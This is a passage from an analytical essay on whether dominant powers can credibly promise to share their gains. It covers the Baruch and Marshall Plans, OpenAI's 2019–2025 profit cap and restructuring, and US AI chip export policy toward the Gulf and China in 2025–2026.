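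### Whether either side wanted an atomic agreement

Those who doubt that the United States wanted agreement can cite the changes made to the plan before Baruch presented it. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and chose Baruch because he trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch then added mandatory inspection backed by sanctions. The plan would also have weakened the veto, Stalin's main protection in the United Nations, where he was usually outnumbered. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American nuclear monopoly.

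The case for American sincerity is that a government that wanted the Baruch Plan to succeed would have asked for much the same terms. It would have wanted proof that nobody else was building a bomb before it destroyed its own, and it had good reason to trade away a lead that its advisers expected to be short. Sincere and insincere American governments would both have insisted on "controls first" (a pooling outcome, in signalling models), so Moscow could infer little from the terms about which type it faced.

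The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946. In October, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Molotov proposed adding international control and inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed within two days. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so this concession may have had more to do with public opinion than with reaching a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

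If Gromyko was right, the United States could not have won Soviet agreement with a better signal. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about how a rival willing to bargain would respond.

At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report, whose text appears in a cable from Gromyko (Wilson Center, 1946), stated that a ban alone could not protect states that complied. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programmes, and in November 1948 a draft directive to the Soviet delegation still stated that production quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons.

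### Marshall's offer and what it cost

Marshall's speech at Harvard University in June 1947 gave few details. He wanted the European countries to take the initiative and agree on what they needed, while the United States would help them draw up a programme and then support it. He said the policy was not directed "against any country or doctrine", but warned that the United States would oppose governments or parties that tried to profit from human misery.

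The United States eventually spent close to $13 billion on the Marshall Plan, according to *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy* (Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, 2005). Saylor Academy gives Britain's share as about 26 percent, France's as 18 percent and West Germany's as 11 percent, which would come to roughly $3.4 billion, $2.3 billion and $1.4 billion. About 18 countries took part, but the Soviet Union received nothing.

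Soviet leaders knew none of these figures when they made their decision in the summer of 1947. Marshall had not named a sum and Congress had not yet voted the money, so in Quek's terms the United States had announced a cost without sinking it. Moscow had to judge the offer from the speech, the newspapers, its embassies and its spies. Later, when the spending began, other governments could see that the offer to Western Europe had been serious.

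### Why Molotov went to Paris

Parrish and Narinsky (1994), in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, used newly opened Soviet archives to show that Moscow did not reject the offer at once. On 21 June the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a positive reply to a British and French invitation to discuss it in Paris. The next day Molotov told his ambassadors in Warsaw, Prague and Belgrade that he wanted the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav governments to take part as well.

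He was also collecting opinions about the American motive. The economist Evgenii Varga argued that the United States expected a slump and needed to sell billions of dollars' worth of goods abroad, even to buyers who could never pay. Since the Americans had to lend the money, Varga reasoned, they would try to gain as much political advantage from it as they could. Nikolai Novikov, the ambassador in Washington, saw the offer as an attempt to build a Western European bloc against the Soviet Union, but he recommended going to Paris to find out the terms and perhaps change them.

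Molotov arrived with a delegation of more than 100, which suggests he had not come only to refuse. He was instructed to find out how much aid the Americans would give, in what form and on what conditions. He was to argue that each country should submit its own list of needs, without anyone examining its resources or planning its economy. He was also to oppose any use of German resources that did not settle the Soviet claim to reparations for war damage.

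The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, wanted a joint programme, with a multinational committee to study each country's request and coordinate the aid. Congress was tired of separate grants that seemed to achieve little, so a collection of national requests would probably not have satisfied it. For Moscow, however, a joint programme would have meant opening Eastern Europe's economies to Western influence and tying them more closely to Western markets.

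Early on 30 June, Molotov received a cable with intelligence from London that Will Clayton, an American under secretary of state, had agreed with British ministers that a main committee would direct the recovery programme outside the United Nations and that Germany was the key to the European economy. According to the cable, they had also agreed to oppose paying reparations to the Soviet Union out of current German production. Western records released later show that this information was accurate. Molotov then took a harder line, and on 2 July he refused to take part and left.

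Molotov's three reasons for leaving are therefore hard to separate. The joint programme threatened Soviet control of Eastern Europe, the plans for Germany threatened reparations, and the intelligence suggested that the Americans and British had settled the main questions before he arrived. The first probably mattered most, because Soviet leaders went on to make considerable sacrifices to protect their control of Eastern Europe, while the Paris talks had not changed the dispute over reparations.

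### How Moscow read the money

A payment is a costly signal only if the receiver believes it is costly. On Varga's account, Marshall aid would cost the United States little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States lends $5 billion and never gets it back, but the exports save it from a slump that would have cost $7 billion. It gains $2 billion by lending, so a hostile American government would lend as readily as a friendly one. Varga's predicted slump was a guess about the American economy, but Moscow judged the offer partly by it.

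Even if the United States had taken a real loss on the Marshall Plan, its motive would have been unclear. It might have been paying to feed Europe, to keep communists out of power in France and Italy, or to draw Poland and Czechoslovakia away from the Soviet Union. It had several of these aims at once. Yoder finds the same uncertainty in China's projects abroad.

Eastern Europe's reaction made the least friendly explanation more convincing. On 5 July Molotov asked the Soviet Union's allies to attend the next conference in Paris, attack the plan there, and then walk out, taking as many other delegations with them as they could. But the Czechoslovak and Polish governments were interested in the aid. Within three days Moscow told its allies to stay away instead, because it feared that some would not leave the conference when asked.

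Czechoslovakia had already agreed to attend, so Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow on 9 July. Kaplan and Mastný wrote the introduction and analysis for the published Czechoslovak minutes of the meeting. In the passages Parrish quotes, Stalin called the promised credits "very uncertain" and said the great powers were using them as a pretext to form a Western bloc and isolate the Soviet Union. He said Czechoslovakia's attendance was a question of friendship. The Czechoslovak government withdrew its acceptance two days later.

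Stalin's two complaints make sense together if he thought that the Soviet Union would get little money while the countries around it got enough to change sides. They would normally conflict, since an offer that never produces any money cannot buy many allies. Generosity towards a rival's partners can frighten the rival, and a larger payment can frighten it more. An AI leader that offered cheap computing power to its rival's partners could expect a similar reaction.

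In September the deputy foreign minister, Vyshinsky, called the plan a glaring example of how the United States ignored the United Nations (*Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*, 1947). That month European communist parties met in Poland and formed the Cominform, which Moscow used to coordinate resistance to the plan and tighten its hold on Eastern Europe.

### Whether Moscow was supposed to accept the aid

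American officials at the time and the first historians of the Marshall Plan saw it as a defence against Soviet expansion, and took the Soviet refusal as proof of hostility. Later historians whom Parrish calls revisionists emphasised the American search for open markets and thought it natural for a state outside the capitalist economy to refuse.

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe go further and argue, with good evidence, that the Truman administration did nearly everything it could to keep Moscow out. In London, Clayton told the British that the Soviet Union did not need food, fuel or fibre and so had little claim to short-term aid, and that Soviet policy would have to change radically before the American public would pay for more. George Kennan, one of the plan's designers, thought the Soviet economy too weak to contribute much to a joint programme. Bevin and Bidault each told the American ambassador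 in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. The two men had invited Molotov largely because excluding him would have caused trouble with the left at home.

Parrish accepts most of these facts but describes the outcome as a tragedy in which both sides acted mainly from fear. The Americans feared economic collapse in Western Europe, Stalin feared losing Eastern Europe, and each took steps that looked aggressive to the other. He acknowledges that he had no record of the Politburo's deliberations, so his account of Stalin's reasoning is partly inference.

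Narinsky, in his half of the paper, also thinks the terms made Soviet acceptance doubtful from the start. But he points out that Molotov's instructions ruled out any review of national resources, and the Western governments would not accept a programme without one. A friendlier invitation might therefore not have been enough. Other historians have criticised Cox and Kennedy-Pipe for neglecting Germany, where the two sides already disagreed about reparations and industry.

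The United States made its offer to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in the same speech, but the records suggest that it wanted the East Europeans to accept and had little wish for the Soviet Union to do so. Bevin told Clayton that Russia could not hold its satellites against the attraction of help with economic revival. The Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* describes American, British and French diplomats working to bring Eastern European countries into the programme. Marshall's officials would admit those countries only if they gave up their almost exclusive economic ties with the Soviet Union.

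Narinsky considers Molotov's departure a serious diplomatic blunder, and Bidault later said that Molotov had chosen "the only way to lose for sure". If Molotov had stayed, the Americans would have had to fund a programme that included the Soviet Union, exclude it openly, or abandon the plan. Moscow would have learned more about American intentions from any of these than from Marshall's speech. The risk of staying was that Poland and Czechoslovakia would accept the money in the meantime.

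### Reassuring the partners: Ikenberry's argument

America's partners had their own reasons to worry about its power. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that they accepted American leadership after 1945 because the United States bound itself. A state that has just won a major war knows that its advantage will fade, so it may prefer a lasting order on good terms to winning every dispute while it can. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The victor can ease both fears by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power and give the others a say.

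Ikenberry argues that such institutions become harder to leave as governments and businesses build their plans around them. In Fearon's terms, the penalty for breaking away grows with time, which would partly address Patell and Guest's power shift problem. Ikenberry also thinks America's open political system helped, because allies could watch its decisions being debated and lobby to change them.

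The Marshall Plan fits part of this account, because the European governments prepared the recovery programme together and so had some influence over how the United States spent its money. The Marshall Foundation's *The Marshall Plan 1941 1951* (2014) credits the plan with starting Western Europe's movement towards unity, a peacetime community across the North Atlantic, and the economic foundations of a defence against Soviet pressure.

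That last achievement is also the basis of the main objection to Ikenberry. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and threats, reply that the United States treated its partners well because it needed them against the Soviet Union. Parrish cites research showing that in the spring of 1947 American officials feared that economic collapse would bring communists to power in France and Italy and endanger American security. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe describe the Soviet threat as cementing the new relationship between Britain and the United States. The United States did not share where it saw less need to, and it was still withholding atomic information from Britain while paying for Britain's recovery.

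Ikenberry's best evidence comes from after 1991, when NATO and the other Western institutions survived and grew despite the Soviet Union's collapse. If the Soviet threat alone had held them together, they should have weakened much more. Their survival supports his argument but is not a severe test of it, because staying in these institutions required fairly little of the United States, and they did not stop it from invading Iraq in 2003 over the objections of France and Germany. Before 1991, the need for allies and the institutions both gave the United States reason to show restraint, so nobody can say how much restraint the institutions would have produced alone.

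### What Moscow and Western Europe could rely on

The Baruch Plan gave Moscow a detailed list of steps in June 1946, but Moscow could not know how the United States would behave at the last one. In July 1947 Moscow knew, partly from its spies, that Washington and London were planning a recovery programme around Western Europe and Germany. It had better information about the Marshall Plan than about the Baruch Plan, and more reason to dislike what it learned. Greater transparency would have reassured Moscow only if the American plans themselves had been less threatening to it.

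Once the Soviet Union had accepted either offer, little would have held the United States to it. Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority's plants would have given the Soviet Union leverage over the United States only in the final stage. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States could have stopped its aid at any time, and few American voters would have punished a president for cutting off Stalin. The Soviet Union's real protection was its army in Europe and, from 1949, its own bomb. It was right not to give these up for either offer as it stood, but it may still have been unwise to refuse to keep negotiating.

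Western European governments could see that even a selfish American government had reason to pay them, because the United States feared communist gains in their countries. They also received the benefits early. According to Saylor Academy, Western European industrial production rose by 35 percent between 1948 and 1952, though most historians doubt that the aid alone caused the recovery. Once factories were running again, the United States could not undo the recovery by ending the aid. Stronger economies also gave these governments a better outside option if American policy changed.

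The United States still needed its Western European partners for decades after the Marshall Plan payments ended, so the plan never tested whether the United States would have kept paying partners it could do without. The Soviet threat helped keep the American promise to Western Europe credible. A state whose lead in AI removed the threat from its rival would also lose one of its main reasons for treating its partners well.

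## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025

No higher authority could hold the United States to the offers it made in the 1940s. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its promise to share the gains from AI under the laws of Delaware and California, where officials could examine any change to the promise and ask a court to stop it. A country that dominated AI might face nobody with that power, so its promise should be harder to enforce than one like OpenAI's.

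In March 2019 OpenAI promised to cap its investors' profits, and it assigned everything above the cap to a nonprofit. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and gave the nonprofit shares in the company instead.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, far more than it expected to raise from donors. It created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

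An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* explains. If the stake had paid out $600 million, the investor would have kept all of it and the nonprofit would have received nothing extra. If the stake would have paid out $5 billion without a cap, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion.

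Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100x cap did not apply to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, according to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), signed by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several legal and policy advocates, points out that OpenAI had not disclosed the details as of November 2025. Outsiders therefore could not work out how much OpenAI had to earn before the nonprofit began to collect.

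The nonprofit's board had rules to protect it from investors. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the company, and only members without one could vote on payouts. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns. But OpenAI warned that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". The public was supposed to benefit from profits above the cap, but the board held the claim to them and could agree to exchange it for something else.

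### Why the cap was cheap to promise

In 2019 the investor in the example might have seen a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion payout and otherwise expected less than $1 billion. The cap would take $4 billion of the large payout and nothing from a smaller one, so its expected cost was $40 million. If the chance of the large payout later rose to 30 percent, the expected cost would rise to $1.2 billion, although the terms of the cap had not changed.

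A proposal from the same period depends on this timing. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe, who later proposed Chips for Peace, suggested with several colleagues that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The donation would work like an income tax, with brackets set by the company's profits as a share of the world's total output:

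| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year from then on. They calculate that for a company with a 1 percent chance in 2019 of earning that much, the expected cost of signing would be about $649 million, discounted at 10 percent a year. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Recalculating from their stated assumptions gives closer to $1 billion, which is still tiny compared with the eventual payments. With a 30 percent chance, the expected cost would be thirty times as high, and it would roughly double for every seven years earlier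 the profits came.

Companies are more willing to sign because the commitment costs little at first, but signing costs the same for a company that expects to escape later as for one that means to keep its word. The commitment then has to hold once it becomes expensive, which is also when a fixed penalty fails in Patell and Guest's model.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them but can cost a great deal later. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Companies keep promises of this kind, but Zuckerberg owned his options and could have sued to enforce them. The intended beneficiaries of OpenAI's cap had no such right and depended on a board and public officials to act for them.

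O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would evade the clause through contractual loopholes, creative accounting or open defiance. OpenAI instead negotiated new terms with the parties that could have blocked the change.

### How OpenAI removed the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general had already opened a review in October, after news of the plan came out.

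The following April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained serious misconceptions about the company's charitable focus and plans. By then OpenAI had given up part of its plan, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control but the caps would still go.

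Altman's explanation is quoted in an October 2025 post in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter. Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Lovely replies that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would have little reason to fight them unless they thought this had become likely. Altman's argument has some force, since investors may prefer a rival with no cap even if they doubt that the cap would ever affect them. But competition also makes enormous profits less likely for any one company, so keeping the cap would have cost investors less.

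OpenAI also said it needed the money, writing in May 2025 that its founders had not foreseen needing hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Lovely quotes, answered that a cap of 100 times did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds.

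Investors had put in large sums under the old structure, but some of that money depended on changing it. Lovely predicted that OpenAI would not have to pay back $26.6 billion because its investors would accept the new structure in return for an end to the caps, and he considers this prediction correct. This supports OpenAI's claim that keeping the caps would have been expensive, but it doesn't show that the company could not have found other investors, or that it had to lift the caps on existing investments.

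The deal closed on 28 October 2025, and Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

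### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could intervene because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Both agreed not to object to the deal if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

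Most of these conditions concern control and safety. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in that mission or in who controls the company. A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

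Not For Private Gain judged this a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control. One of its two main worries about the foundation's power over directors was that almost all of the foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. The other was that shareholders could remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

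Todor Markov, a former employee, was more positive. According to Obsolete, he thought the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. That duty is the foundation's best protection, but the California agreement leaves the foundation's board free to give up the special shares that carry its control. The attorney general would get advance notice and could go to court, but has no automatic veto.

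None of the conditions kept the cap or guaranteed the foundation a fixed share of future profits. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of Jennings's aims, and she hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

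Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the exact value of the nonprofit's old claim, because the caps are not public, but an invented total allows a rough comparison. Suppose that investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before reaching their caps. Until then, the nonprofit would have owned about 2 percent of the company, a figure from 2023 news reports that Not For Private Gain cites. It would have received everything paid out after that. The comparison treats the company's value as the total it will ever pay out, and ignores any shares the company issues later.

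| Value of the company | Nonprofit's claim with the cap | The foundation's 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| **$500 billion**, the value implied by the October 2025 deal | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| **$5 trillion**, ten times as much | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |
| **$30.9 trillion**, Lovely's AGI scenario | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion, plus the warrant |

The last figure is highly speculative. Lovely derived it from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world. For the $5 trillion case, he cites a report in the technology publication The Information that the warrant could bring the foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Those shares would close only a small part of the gap.

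With these numbers, the foundation is better off with shares if the company ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse off above that. If the only possible values were $500 billion and $5 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average once the chance of the higher value passed about 4 percent. Counting the warrant at $300 billion raises that threshold only to just under 5 percent.

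The result depends heavily on the invented total for the caps. If they added up to $4 trillion, the old claim would be worth $1 trillion in the middle case, less than the shares. The legal scholar Rose Chan Loui also read the old terms less generously, saying in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits. Even so, half of $5 trillion would be $2.5 trillion, almost twice the value of the shares.

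The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Lovely quotes, criticized the exchange, writing that from the public's point of view OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history." Not For Private Gain would have been pleased with the deal if the shares and the warrant came close to the expected value of the old claim, based on the projections OpenAI shows its investors, but it thought this unlikely.

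### The case for equity now

Taylor defended the deal by saying that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Its old claim might not have paid anything for decades, if ever. The nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. Money that arrives after AGI would come too late to prevent any harm or job disruption that AI causes before then.

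Continued fundraising would also have delayed the nonprofit's share of profits, because each new investor would have had to receive a return first. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). With a cap of eight times the investment, that round alone would have added almost $1 trillion to the amount investors could receive before the nonprofit collected the excess.

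Shares may also be harder to take away. Every owner now holds the same type of ordinary stock, so anything that lowers the value of the foundation's stock will usually hurt Microsoft and the employees too. Under the cap, each dollar the nonprofit lost could go to an investor. A claim to $4 trillion that investors have an even chance of overturning is worth only $2 trillion on average, and investors would have had more reason to overturn it as profits grew. The greater security of shares seems the best argument for the exchange, though the foundation's percentage can still shrink when the company sells new shares. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion and the foundation bought none, a 26 percent stake would have fallen to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion.

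By December 2026, the foundation's latest tax filing had given the public more information about its wealth. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets. A year earlier, outsiders had been unable to judge what those rights were worth.

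The foundation has given away very little of this so far. It awarded about $41 million in 2025 and promised in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year. By early December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research, protection against AI's risks and similar causes, but had set no time frame as of March, according to WTOP News. A charity cannot quickly sell a stake this large in a private company, so slow spending doesn't prove bad faith. But the case for having equity now depends on the foundation using it early.

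The defence is strongest if OpenAI becomes a large but ordinary company, whereas the cap was meant for a far greater success. Altman had said a company that built AGI might capture so much of all future value that no single group of investors should have it. In that case, the foundation would now receive roughly a quarter of the gains, plus whatever the warrant adds, rather than nearly all of them, as it once expected.

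### A public promise, renegotiated

OpenAI's promise was far easier to observe than Roosevelt's. The company published the cap in 2019 and announced its plan to restructure ten months before it completed the deal, so former staff, charities and officials had time to object. Their objections had some effect. The nonprofit kept formal control, and its stake grew from between 9 and 19 percent of the company (a reported $30 billion) to 26 percent. But outsiders could not judge the price, because they could not see the size of the caps or the formula for the warrant.

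OpenAI still had to satisfy charity law in 2025, and the two elected officials who could enforce it used their power mainly to protect control and safety. California also stood to gain from OpenAI's goodwill, and the first condition in its agreement is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were discussing leaving if the restructuring failed, although Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. An enforcer that wants the promiser's business is in a position like Canada's in 1946, when Canada chose not to press the United States on Britain's behalf.

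The other parties that could block the deal had their own interests to protect. Microsoft consented in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion, and the deal was to free other investors from the caps. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its mission but lost in 2026 because he had sued too late. His attorney planned to appeal. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which would give more people a reason to oppose restoring the cap.

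Investors had accepted the cap when enormous profits looked remote, and OpenAI renegotiated it once such profits looked possible. OpenAI still needed permission and had to give the nonprofit something in return. A government that regretted a similar promise could change its own law, and the foreign countries it had promised a share would have no attorney general to represent them.

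## What the United States and China have pledged and paid for in AI

As of 4 December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have promised other countries a share of what it would gain by dominating AI. Both governments have made smaller promises, and companies in both countries have sold or given away a good deal of AI technology.

Other states can infer different things from sales, gifts, access and promises. A sale earns the seller money, so it is weak evidence of a willingness to share, even if the buyer benefits a great deal. A gift leaves the giver worse off, unless it gets something in return. Access lets the recipient use a system that the provider still controls and can switch off. A promise may require nothing of its maker until it falls due. One project can combine several of these. A data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, may hold chips sold by one American company,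 give access to models run by another, and depend on a promise of more chips later.

### American exports and the Gulf

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims include extending American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on technology from American adversaries.

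The programme mainly promotes sales. If Washington lent a foreign buyer $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, the gift would be only the $20 million a year the buyer saved in interest, because the buyer would still have to repay the $1 billion. A later president could revoke the order, although the government would normally have to honour loan contracts it had already signed.

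The largest single project is a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced in May 2025. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) puts its expected cost at more than $30 billion. The campus will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The White House said at the time that the UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE.

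Much of the sunk cost therefore falls on the UAE and on companies, not on the American government. Britain was in a similar position in 1943, when it did its part first and relied on the United States to follow. The UAE is better protected than Britain was, because the buildings and any installed chips stay in Abu Dhabi. But it will need newer chips within a few years, and those require American licences.

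Washington has granted some of these licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Humain has since announced plans with Nvidia for an 84-megawatt project and aims to have more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, according to The National. The project would supply about 1.4 percent of that target.

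On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and would impose a "tremendous tax" on those that did, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). He had helped unveil the Abu Dhabi campus 18 months earlier. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) called the threat a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned data centres in the region.

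Trump's threat to bar U.S. firms from building data centres overseas may never be carried out. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) cites reports that he had not discussed the idea with his cabinet, and notes that only Congress can impose taxes. The White House did not explain how a ban would work, and three days after the threat Trump was still only looking to impose one, as Hale (2026) reported in *We're going to keep it all in this country*. A ban might also not cover data centres owned by Gulf companies. Even so, Patell and Guest's worry that leaders in office may change their minds already applies, well before anyone has a decisive advantage.

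Trump had already objected to Google's plan to spend €13 billion on AI infrastructure in Finland. He said in September that if American companies built data centres abroad, "those other countries will make a fortune, and we won't" (Freedom Bunker, *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax*, 2026). He was talking about private investment, not aid or a global fund, but a president who counts an ally's gain from AI as an American loss would probably find it hard to defend a much larger transfer.

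David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was both a risk and "a tremendous opportunity" for the Gulf, since companies are looking for more stable places to put their digital services. Attracting those companies would strengthen the Gulf states' outside option, but that option is limited for now because their planned data centres rely heavily on American chips and tighter export controls could delay them.

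### Chips for China and duties for partners

American chip sales to China are even easier to stop. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. By July the department had assured Nvidia it would grant the licences. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds.

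Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A buyer that expects the seller to change the rules again has good reason to build its own chips, even if they are worse.

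Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). It added that its absence had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump defending chip sales to China on the grounds that China would make chips itself if the United States did not sell them. He wanted China to have only "older chips" and said he would accept selling it none.

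Chinese companies had also been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to stop or obtain a licence, according to Freedom Bunker. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the same problem in January, but it stalled in the Senate, so the restriction is a department rule rather than a statute.

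A day before the rule appeared, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States had signed with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. All take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy systems and networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

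The partners may benefit from safer supply chains and joint action against economic coercion. But much of what they promised helps the United States keep its lead, and the declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, not a share of AI income. Freedom Bunker lists Singapore among five countries whose chip imports became subject to case-by-case licences on 16 November. If the list is right, Singapore faced new limits on buying American technology within about a day of agreeing to protect it. Washington had a security reason for the limits, since Chinese companies were using data centres in third countries, but they would still burden Singapore.

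### Chinese courses, institutions and open models

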